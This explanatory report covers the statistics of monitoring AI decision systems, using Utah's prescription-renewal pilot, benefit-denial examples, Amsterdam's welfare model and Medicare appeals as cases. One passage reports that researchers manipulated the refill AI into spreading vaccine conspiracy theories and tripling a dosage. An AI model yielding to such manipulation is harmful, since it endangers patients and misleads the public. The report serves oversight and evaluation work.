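The evidence rules out only error rates above these limits, so the true rate could be far lower, or even zero. For the ten patients on blood thinners, the shortcut is too rough and the full formula is needed. It gives a limit of 26% if all ten cases are handled without an error.

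The rule also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, that the AI stays the same, and that the reviewers recognise every serious error. In phase one, prescriptions reached patients only after a doctor had approved them, so the absence of injuries is evidence about the AI and the doctor together. Only the doctors' reviews are evidence about how the AI would do by itself.

The first two phases together can't get the limit down to 0.1%. If each patient renews one prescription, doctors would need another 1,750 clean reviews in phase three. That takes 17,500 renewals if doctors review 10% of them, or 35,000 if they review 5%. Pavelle, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back for second and third prescriptions, which would bring in reviews faster. But several renewals for one patient are weaker evidence than the same number for different patients, because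 the AI may repeat the same mistake or work from the same correct history each time.

Sampling works well for common problems but can miss rare ones. If two doctors would still both reject 3% of the AI's renewals, 10,000 renewals would include 300 of these, and a 10% sample would contain about 30. If only ten of the 10,000 renewals are seriously wrong, a 10% sample has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of missing all ten, and a 5% sample has about a 60% chance. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, doctors would have to review about 26% of renewals.

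Doctronic could catch more errors with the same amount of work by sampling the riskier drugs more heavily. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 renewals are for those drugs and contain six of the ten serious errors. Doctors who now review 1,000 renewals at random could instead review all 500 renewals for the riskier drugs and 500 of the others. Careful reviewers would then find all six errors in the first group. To estimate the overall error rate, Doctronic would have to weight each group's error rate by its share of all renewals.

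### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April, which 11 of its 14 members signed. They wrote that each refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had told them about the agreement only once the system was live, more than ten weeks after the parties signed it. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the message was "no, you don't have a say in it".

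The state refused to suspend the pilot. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The department denied any financial interest in the outcome and invited the board to look at the data. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic was taking part in the process "as designed", with doctors involved throughout. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

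The state's answer is convincing for phase one, when doctors approve the system's work. If they read the files properly, the system can hardly be more dangerous than they are. But the answer doesn't settle the board's main objection, which concerns the renewals that no doctor has assessed, starting in phase two. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, also wrote to the board in June to express concern and urge it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

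The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) contains the state's best defence of the later phases. Critics wanted Doctronic to see each patient's full health record, because Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed but not blood tests, diagnoses or doctors' notes. The Office replied that ordinary renewals often happen without the full record too. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and most states let pharmacists give emergency refills based on dispensing history alone. Refusing renewals also does harm, because some patients then go without their medication. The Office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring full records would exclude many of them.

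The comparison with pharmacists is limited because an emergency refill in Utah covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, and the pharmacist may know the patient. The Office conceded that past records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic does. As a compromise, it required Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment. Patients may decline both, but Doctronic has to record why.

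The Office also argued that full records would add only modest safety because the drug list already excluded the medicines for which they matter most. Yet the same memo gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of useful information in those records, and both kinds of drug are on the list. It then proposes several new restrictions:

- Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, should come off the list.
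- Patients on three blood-thinning drugs should answer questions about bleeding before every refill, and any positive answer should send the case to a doctor. They should also have current laboratory results on file and see a doctor at about 90 days.
- The AI should never renew a short course of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a doctor at 60 days and every three months after that.
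- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

These changes are sensible and support the board's case that the original list included drugs unsuited to automatic renewal. The Office said the concerns behind them came from public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. Consulting those boards before launch would probably have revealed the problems several months earlier.

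The memo also covers liability. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget quotes, had found the contract unclear about what Doctronic would owe an injured patient.

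Deliberate misuse is another risk. In March, security researchers said they had tricked the system behind the refill service into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories and tripling a patient's prescribed dose. The Office acknowledged that an outside report had found weaknesses, but judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and would block controlled substances. Doctors who review a sample of ordinary patients might not see such attacks, so the state would need to test for them separately.

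### New pilots before the first had finished

Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after launch. In July, according to ABC News, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Its agreement had a 12-month term starting on 24 October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to 12 more months. Patients couldn't use the service until January, which left about nine and a half months of the original term for all three phases, and the first phase took up most of that.

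Meanwhile, the state had also begun to widen AI's authority by adding new kinds of decisions. The Utah Department of Commerce approved a pilot with the company Legion for renewing psychiatric maintenance drugs. Three more pilots followed in October 2026, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually run without human review. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that August AI is among the companies taking part and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

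The acne pilot gives an AI the most authority. Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot runs for one year and takes only patients with mild to moderate acne (TechSpot, 2026, *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients*). In a renewal, a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it for some time without serious trouble. A first prescription has none of those protections. Doctronic's results therefore provide little evidence about how safely Nolla's AI will work, so Nolla's count of clean cases has to start from zero.

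Utah launched the October pilots with outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). This was an improvement, because Doctronic's published results had depended on the company's own doctors.

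## What can the pattern of decisions reveal before any outcome is known?

In Utah, a doctor had to read each file before anyone knew whether the AI had made a good decision. A deployer can count approvals and denials much sooner, but must then work out what a change in the counts means.

### What to record

The benefits agency needs to record each decision's result, the amounts claimed and awarded, the stated reason, the time the agent took, the office, the type of claim, and the versions of the model and prompt. It can then break the decisions down by these fields and find changes in their distribution that don't show up in the daily totals.

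Denials might hold steady at 20% while the share of them that cite a missing document rises from 30% to 60%. The upload page may have broken, in which case the agency is refusing people who sent everything. A change in processing time can also indicate a fault. If the agent used to take 40 seconds on a claim and now takes five, it may have stopped opening the attachments. When a vendor introduces a new model gradually, the old and new versions run side by side for a few days, and version numbers let the agency compare their decisions. If the agency assigns claims to the two versions at random, any difference beyond chance comes from the model.

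### Control charts

A *control chart* plots a figure for each day between an upper and a lower limit. Walter Shewhart invented it for factories at Bell Labs in the 1920s. A day outside the limits is unusual enough to investigate. For a share such as the denial rate, the limits conventionally lie three standard deviations (three sigma) either side of the normal rate, as in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*:

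limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the normal rate and n is the number of cases that day. The agency's agent normally denies 20% of its 500 daily claims, so one standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The limits are three standard deviations either side of 20%, at 14.6% and 25.4%, so 74 to 126 denials count as normal.

If the denial rate jumped to 30%, or about 150 denials a day, the chart would almost certainly show it on the first day. A rise to 22% is much harder to detect. Denials would exceed the upper limit on only about 4% of days, so the agency would wait 25 working days on average for the first signal, and in that time the agent would deny about 250 more claims than usual.

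Small groups make this worse. For a group with 50 claims a day, the limits are about 3% and 37%, so a rise from 20% to 30% would cross the upper limit on only one day in seven. If the agency pools a week's claims instead, the limits narrow to 12.4% and 27.6%, and it has about an 80% chance of catching the same rise in the first full week.

Three-sigma limits produce a false alarm on roughly one day in 370. That is tolerable for one chart, but an agency with 40 charts for different offices, claim types and groups would get a false alarm about every nine days. The formula assumes that claims are independent. When a factory closes, 60 nearly identical claims may arrive on the same day, so real counts usually vary more than the formula predicts. The agency should check the limits against several months of its own figures and widen them if necessary.

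### Slow changes and daily checks

A control chart treats each day separately, so it doesn't use the combined evidence from a run of slightly high days. A *cumulative-sum chart*, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up that evidence. Course notes from Auburn University describe its main use as detecting gradual shifts.

The agency normally sees 100 denials a day and wants to catch a rise to 110. It takes the halfway point, 105, and keeps a running total:

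today's total = yesterday's total + today's denials − 105, or zero if the result is negative

An ordinary day pulls the total back towards zero, while a lasting rise pushes it up. The agency investigates when the total passes 45, which is about five standard deviations of the daily count. Here is a bad week and a half:

| Day | Denials | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | +7 | 7 |
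| 2 | 103 | −2 | 5 |
| 3 | 115 | +10 | 15 |
| 4 | 109 | +4 | 19 |
| 5 | 118 | +13 | 32 |
| 6 | 107 | +2 | 34 |
| 7 | 121 | +16 | 50 |

All seven days are within the control chart's limits, but the running total passes 45 on day seven. If denials average 110 a day, the running total takes nine or ten days to raise an alarm, compared with 25 for the control chart. The agency needs a second running total to catch a fall in denials.

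Staff who look at the figures every evening may also run an ordinary significance test each time, which makes false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if staff run it once, but a 64% chance of at least one if they run it on each of 20 days' claims. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) points to "anytime-valid" tests, which stay reliable however often people check them and whenever they stop. *WATCH* (2025) develops tests of this kind for deployed AI systems.

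One such test works like a bet. The agency starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the denial rate has risen from 20% to 22%. Each denial multiplies the stake by 0.22/0.20, or 1.1, and every other decision multiplies it by 0.78/0.80, or 0.975. If the true rate is still 20%, the bet is fair, because the stake stays the same on average (0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 1). A fair bet has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. The agency can check the stake after every claim and raise the alarm if it reaches 20, and the overall chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

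If the true rate is 22% and the bet starts when the change happens, the stake reaches 20 after about 2,500 claims, or five working days. If the bet has already been running for a few normal months, the stake will have shrunk almost to nothing and will take a long time to recover. This test therefore suits a known starting point, such as the day of a model update. For changes that could come at any time, the cumulative sum is a better choice.

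### The population stability index

The *population stability index* compares two whole distributions. Banks use it mainly to check whether current loan applicants resemble the ones in the data behind a credit model, but it works for decisions too. For each category, the analyst multiplies the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then adds up the results. If the agency's approvals, denials and escalations move from 70/20/10 to 60/30/10, the calculation is:

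| Result | Old share | New share | Change | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Denied | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Escalated | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Index** | | | | | **0.056** |

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual thresholds to an example that Lewis gave in 1994. The bank does nothing if the index is below 0.1, looks for the cause if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. By this standard the agency would do nothing, although denials have risen by half. If all the extra denials replaced approvals, the denial rate would have to reach nearly 34% before the index hit 0.1.

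The thresholds are arbitrary and do not depend on the number of cases. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that banks use them without reference to error rates. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases roughly follows a chi-square distribution. For the agency's 500 claims, this gives 500 × 0.056 = 28. With three categories, a value that high would occur by chance less than one time in a million.

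With few cases, the thresholds instead lead to false alarms. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases in ten categories, with no real change, and the index passed 0.25 in 24% of them. An agency that compared ten stated reasons across 50 denials would often investigate a change that had not happened.

Replacing the thresholds with a significance test doesn't fully solve the problem, because the test can flag changes the agency may not care about. Over a month of 10,000 claims, a rise in denials from 20% to 21% is statistically significant, though the index is only 0.0006. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose a related measure that accounts for sample size and requires the user to state in advance how far any share may move, such as two percentage points. With only three possible results, the agency would do better to chart the denial rate directly. The index is more useful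 for long lists, such as 30 stated reasons, that would otherwise need a chart for each item.

### Has the agent changed, or the applicants?

When denials rise from 20% to 30%, the agent may have become stricter, or it may be receiving weaker claims. *Case-mix adjustment* helps distinguish between these explanations. The agency calculates the denial rate for each type of claim, then averages those rates, weighted by the usual mix of claims. In the table below, the usual mix is three-quarters simple claims and one-quarter complicated ones.

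| Month | Simple claims, share of total | Simple claims denied | Complicated claims denied | Overall denial rate | Adjusted denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 75% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| More complicated claims | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Stricter agent | 75% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Stricter agent, easier claims | 90% | 15% | 65% | 20% | 27.5% |

In the last row, the overall rate is unchanged, so a control chart would show nothing. Comparisons between organisations, such as the contractors in Medicare's WISeR programme, need the same adjustment.

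The adjustment only covers differences that the agency records, and complicated claims may have become harder in ways it doesn't record. The agency should also take the type of claim from the application form, not from the agent. Otherwise, if an update makes the agent label more claims as complicated, it will look as if applicants are submitting more complicated claims.

The meaning of recorded facts can also change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for its marketing, which adds an enquiry to every file. The model now rates applicants as riskier, although they are no more likely to default than before.

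### Running the same cases again

A more direct way to isolate the agent's effect on decisions is to give it the same cases before and after a change. The agency keeps a fixed set of old claims and has the agent decide them again with the payment system disconnected. Since the applicants are the same each time, they can't explain any difference in the decisions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running such a set automatically whenever the model, prompt, retrieval method or underlying documents change.

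The agent can give different answers to the same claim by chance, so the agency first has to run the old version twice to measure how often this happens. Suppose the two runs differ on eight of 500 past claims, and the new version differs from the old one on 40. The new version denies 30 claims that the old one approved and approves ten that the old one denied, which raises the denial rate from 20% to 24%.

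On a control chart, a day at 24% would be unremarkable. But if the 40 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about once in 450 tries. The frozen set is much more sensitive because it removes day-to-day variation in the claims.

It also exposes changes that don't affect the totals. If 20 claims had moved in each direction, the denial rate would still be 20%, yet 40 people would have received a different answer. Where the agency knows the correct answers, it can count *negative flips*, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) notes that these can occur even when average accuracy improves. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports an example from models that judge whether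 documents are relevant to a search. With one prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements. Going back would have lost 21.8% of the newer model's, so the upgrade improved accuracy overall. In a benefits office, though, the 6.7% would include people whom the old version would have paid.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three language models score the same research proposals. The newer Mistral model gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Its written justifications were still specific to each proposal, and every response was correctly formatted. An agency that checked only whether the stated reasons looked sensible would not have noticed that the update had gone badly wrong.

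Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- If all scores move up or down together, the deployer can adjust the cut-off.
- If cases change places, no adjustment will restore the old order, and the deployer has to score them again.
- If the scores bunch together, the deployer should not use the new version for that task.

They estimate that about 200 test runs are enough to tell which has happened. The test cases should come from the deployer's own work, because the same Mistral update caused no such collapse on a set of code reviews.

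Deployers can't rely on vendors to announce every change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 connections to language models from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each connection a single letter, "x", and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words or word fragments. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for jumps far outside the usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or a little under one per connection per year. None were at OpenAI, and 34 were in models whose weights are public. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

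This check costs about 14 cents a year per model and can detect even a tiny amount of retraining, but it doesn't show whether any decision would change. It also requires probabilities that were returned by only 23% of the connections the researchers could reach on one large marketplace. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where the vendor allows it. The agency should still run its frozen set both on a schedule and after announced updates.

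A frozen set goes out of date. If the law changes, some of the set's correct answers become wrong, and it contains no examples of new kinds of claim. The agency needs to add recent cases but should keep the old ones as a separate group so that it can still compare versions over time.

### When the distribution is steady and the decisions are not

None of these charts can detect a change in which answer is correct. Solozobov distinguishes three kinds of change, or *drift*, which would look like this in the benefits agency:

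| What changes | Example | Does it show without outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| The cases | More applicants are self-employed | Usually |
| The right answer to the same case | A court rules that students qualify, but the agent still refuses them | No |
| The share of applicants who are entitled | A gang files forged claims | Partly |

Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial drift and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Monitoring the inputs and the model's scores caught every case in which the transactions themselves changed. It missed the cases in which the same kinds of transaction had become fraudulent. A better detector of the same kind wouldn't help, because the inputs and scores don't change in those cases. Fraudsters exploit this by making their transactions resemble legitimate ones.

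A shift can also be correct. If students now qualify because of the court ruling, approvals should rise, and a steady approval rate would suggest that nobody had updated the agent. The agency can prepare by estimating how a rule change will affect approvals before it takes effect. If it expects the approval rate to rise from 70% to 74% and the rate stays at 70%, it should investigate, even though the control chart is flat.

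Software from the company NannyML estimates a model's accuracy before outcomes are known, using the model's stated confidence. Solozobov warns that this estimate is usually too high when the right answers change, because the model's confidence is then also out of date. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks how far each agent's behaviour moves from its starting point. In a simulation with 17 agents, the monitor flagged all seven whose behaviour the researchers had altered and none of the other ten. The alteration was large, however, so the result is only weak evidence that the monitor would detect slow drift in a working office.

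*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It combines a few human judgements with many made by a second model, using the human ones to correct for the second model's mistakes. The researchers tested it on a small model that answered questions, and made the questions harder partway through. The combination raised the alarm sooner, and more accurate second models gave tighter estimates. The agency could take the human judgements from its audit samples. It would need fewer of these judgements, but it would still need some.

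### Differences between groups

A deployer can also compare how the agent treats men and women, or applicants of different ages and nationalities. The simplest measure is the ratio of approval rates. US employment guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign for hiring. The ratio is easy to compute, but it can mislead in both directions, as three invented groups of 1,000 applicants show:

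| Group | Entitled | Approved | Entitled people denied | People not entitled approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 780 (78%) | 40 (5%) | 20 (10%) |
| B | 600 | 610 (61%) | 30 (5%) | 40 (10%) |
| C | 800 | 780 (78%) | 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) |

Group B's approval rate is 0.78 times group A's, just below four-fifths. But the agent makes errors at the same rates in both groups, and B's approval rate is lower because a smaller share of its applicants are entitled. Groups A and C have identical approval rates, yet the agent wrongly denies entitled people in C twice as often as in A. An agency that monitored only the ratio of approval rates would investigate B and miss the higher rate of wrongful denials in C.

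An innocent explanation for a gap still needs checking. The teaching page *Bias and fairness of ML models* calls differences that other attributes account for "explainable discrimination" and notes that they are only sometimes justified. For example, if group B's applications are incomplete more often, the reason may be that the form exists in only one language. The agent would then be applying the rules correctly, but the agency would be turning away people who could have qualified.

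Error rates can be equal across groups by one measure and unequal by another. Entitled people face the same risk of denial in groups A and B, but a denial in A is more than twice as likely to be wrong. The agent denies 220 people in A, 40 of them (18%) wrongly, and 390 in B, 30 of them (8%) wrongly. When groups differ in the share of people who are entitled, an imperfect agent generally can't equalise all of these measures. The deployer has to choose which one matters most, preferably before seeing the results.

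### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam worked through this choice in unusual detail for Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications for possible investigation but did not decide them. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether an investigation was justified, another carried it out and a third made the final decision. Being flagged could still harm applicants, since investigators could demand bank statements or visit their homes.

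The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that it flagged any application with a score above 0.56. Before launch, the city ran the model on applications from 2021–22 and had staff reinvestigate the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the results and calculated four measures for the first version:

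| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth shows the reverse. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a reasonable choice for a system whose main harm was the investigation. The city then gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, according to nationality, until the gap almost disappeared. But this correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tried to correct.

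In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023 after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

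The excess flags were the easier problem to detect, because the city could count them without waiting for any investigation. A likely cause was also obvious, since more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could have fixed this by raising it.

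The bias was harder to detect and explain. The city had to wait for investigators to find out which applicants the model had wrongly flagged, and the sample was small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 14% of them, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged men and 137 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. So the pilot gave the city good reason to doubt that its correction had worked, but weaker evidence that the model was biased against women in particular.

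Having caseworkers screen the same applications as the model would help to show whether the model or the applicants had changed, but published accounts disagree on whether this happened. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a comparison impossible. After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, although its earlier analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

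## What do complaints and appeals show, and what do they miss?

Amsterdam didn't learn which applicants its model had wrongly flagged until investigators reported back. When an agent denies a benefit or a treatment, some errors surface sooner because the people affected object. They may appeal to get a new decision, or complain to report a problem without necessarily asking for anything. Both can alert a deployer to faults it didn't think to test for. But most people who are refused don't appeal, and those who do are not a random sample.

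### Where people drop out

To win an appeal, a wrongly denied applicant has to receive the decision, understand it, decide to contest it, file before the deadline and persuade whoever hears the case. Suppose someone could follow all 2,000 people whom the benefits agency's agent denies in a month:

| Stage | Everyone denied | Wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| Agent denies the claim | 2,000 | 300 |
| Person receives the decision | 1,900 | 280 |
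| Understands the reason and the right to appeal | 1,200 | 210 |
| Decides to contest it | 260 | 160 |
| Files in time | 200 | 135 |
| Wins | 120 | 120 |

In this example, 120 of the 300 wrongly denied people win on appeal, 15 appeal and lose, and 165 never file a valid appeal. Of the example's figures, the agency's records contain only the 2,000 denials, 200 appeals and 120 reversals. To find out where the other people dropped out, the agency could count returned letters, log late appeals, and telephone a random sample of people who didn't appeal. The remedy depends on where they dropped out. A clearer letter could help up to 70 wrongly denied people, while a longer deadline could help 25.

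Real data rarely separate these stages. Private Medicare Advantage plans, which cover more than half of people in Medicare, must report their denials, appeals and reversals to the government. Those counts show how many people appeal, but not why the rest don't. Some probably don't appeal because they have trouble understanding their insurance. A quarter of insured adults have difficulty with specific terms their insurer uses, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

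Patients may also be more likely to appeal when more money is at stake. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two federal inspector general's reports on care after a hospital stay. Patients or their providers appealed 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals (where a stay costs $43,000 on average), 31% for rehabilitation hospitals ($24,000) and 18% for skilled nursing facilities ($16,000). An initial denial delayed this care by five or six days on average, so some patients may have had to make other arrangements before an appeal could help them.

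### A floor under the error rate

The benefits agency reverses 120 of the 200 denials that people appeal, an overturn rate of 60%. Its true rate of wrongful denials is 15%. The overturn rate is much higher because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

The agency can still learn something definite. If every reversal was right, at least 120 of the 2,000 denials were wrongful, or 6%. This floor is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate:

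10% × 60% = 6%

Appeals provide no useful upper limit. If all 1,800 people who didn't appeal had been wrongly denied, the error rate would be 96%, even if the agency decided every appeal correctly. Two more invented agencies, each with 2,000 denials, show why neither the appeal rate nor the overturn rate can stand in for the error rate:

| Agency | Appeals | Reversals | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Floor | True wrongful-denial rate |
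|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 120 | 10% | 60% | 6% | 15% |
| Simpler appeal form | 600 | 240 | 30% | 40% | 12% | 15% |
| Less accurate agent | 200 | 120 | 10% | 60% | 6% | 40% |

The simpler form attracts more appeals, including weaker ones, so the overturn rate falls even though the agent is no more accurate. The less accurate agent produces the same appeal figures as the original because most of the people it wrongly denies never appeal. An audit of unappealed denials would reveal the difference. In the original agency, a random sample of 100 unappealed denials would contain about nine wrongful ones.

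Appeals also miss the agent's 210 wrongful approvals, so they reveal only 120 of its 510 errors, or 24%. An agency that judged agents by appeals alone would give the best score to one that approved every claim, because nobody would appeal. That agent would wrongly approve 1,910 claims a month.

Whoever pays for a wrongful approval has to be the one to object to it. Six employers are suing UnitedHealth over alleged improper claim approvals and undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). Their health plans are self-insured, so they pay their workers' claims themselves and have a reason to check them. Taxpayers who fund a benefits agency can't inspect individual claims, so the agency has to look for wrongful approvals itself.

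### Appeals in Medicare

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

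Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all denials that were reversed, which is 9.3%, or about 380,000. More than 3.6 million others went unchallenged. These figures cover the insurers' whole process, including decisions by people and by software, so they don't measure the accuracy of any AI system.

The same multiplication works for particular kinds of care. The nursing and hospital figures below come from the inspector general's reports, and the last two rows are KFF's figures for traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to the private plans, in 2022:

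| Type of request | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversed, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all types, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

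Appeals over equipment succeeded more than twice as often as appeals over ambulances. But far more people appealed ambulance denials, so the share of all denials proven wrong is about five times higher for ambulances, assuming the reversals were right. Nobody contested 98.5% of the equipment denials, so those decisions could be better or much worse than they look.

New federal rules required a wider group of insurers to publish figures for 2025. In its analysis of the largest ones, KFF found these rates for non-urgent requests:

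| Insurance | Requests denied | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace plans (bought by individuals under the Affordable Care Act) | 18% | 43% |

The 67% success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals isn't directly comparable with the 80.7% for 2024, because the newer analysis leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers and weights the results by enrolment. It also can't provide a floor, because insurers have to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not how many they received. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. The federal agency that runs Medicare has proposed requiring insurers to publish the counts.

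### Reversals that do not prove an error

The number of reversals is a minimum count of wrong decisions only if every reversal was right and the original decision was wrong. A denial can be correct on the evidence available at the time and still be reversed on appeal. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked documents needed to justify the treatment.

Suppose 50 of the benefits agency's 120 reversals relied on a document that the agent hadn't seen. Only the other 70 then show that the agent misapplied the rules to the file it had, which lowers the floor from 6% to 3.5%. Some of the 50 may still involve a fault, for example because the agent didn't ask for the document when the rules required it to, or because the upload page lost it. Whoever decides the appeal should therefore record whether the evidence was new and why the agent hadn't seen it.

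Insurers may also reverse a denial to avoid an outside review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there counts against the plan's star rating, a government measure of quality. If few people appeal, as KFF points out, an insurer may prefer to give in to those who do. The 95% success rate for skilled nursing could therefore mean that insurers routinely refuse necessary care, or that they concede most appeals whatever the merits. Insurers don't have to publish their reasons for each reversal, so someone would have to read the files to find out which.

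Appeals can also uphold wrong denials. In the agency's example, fifteen people who were entitled to the benefit lost their appeals, so the agency would count their denials as correct.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A disputed overturn rate is central to the best-known lawsuit over AI in Medicare Advantage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

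The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with six million others in a database. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the Lokken estate and the other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement, set targets to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined staff who departed from the predictions.

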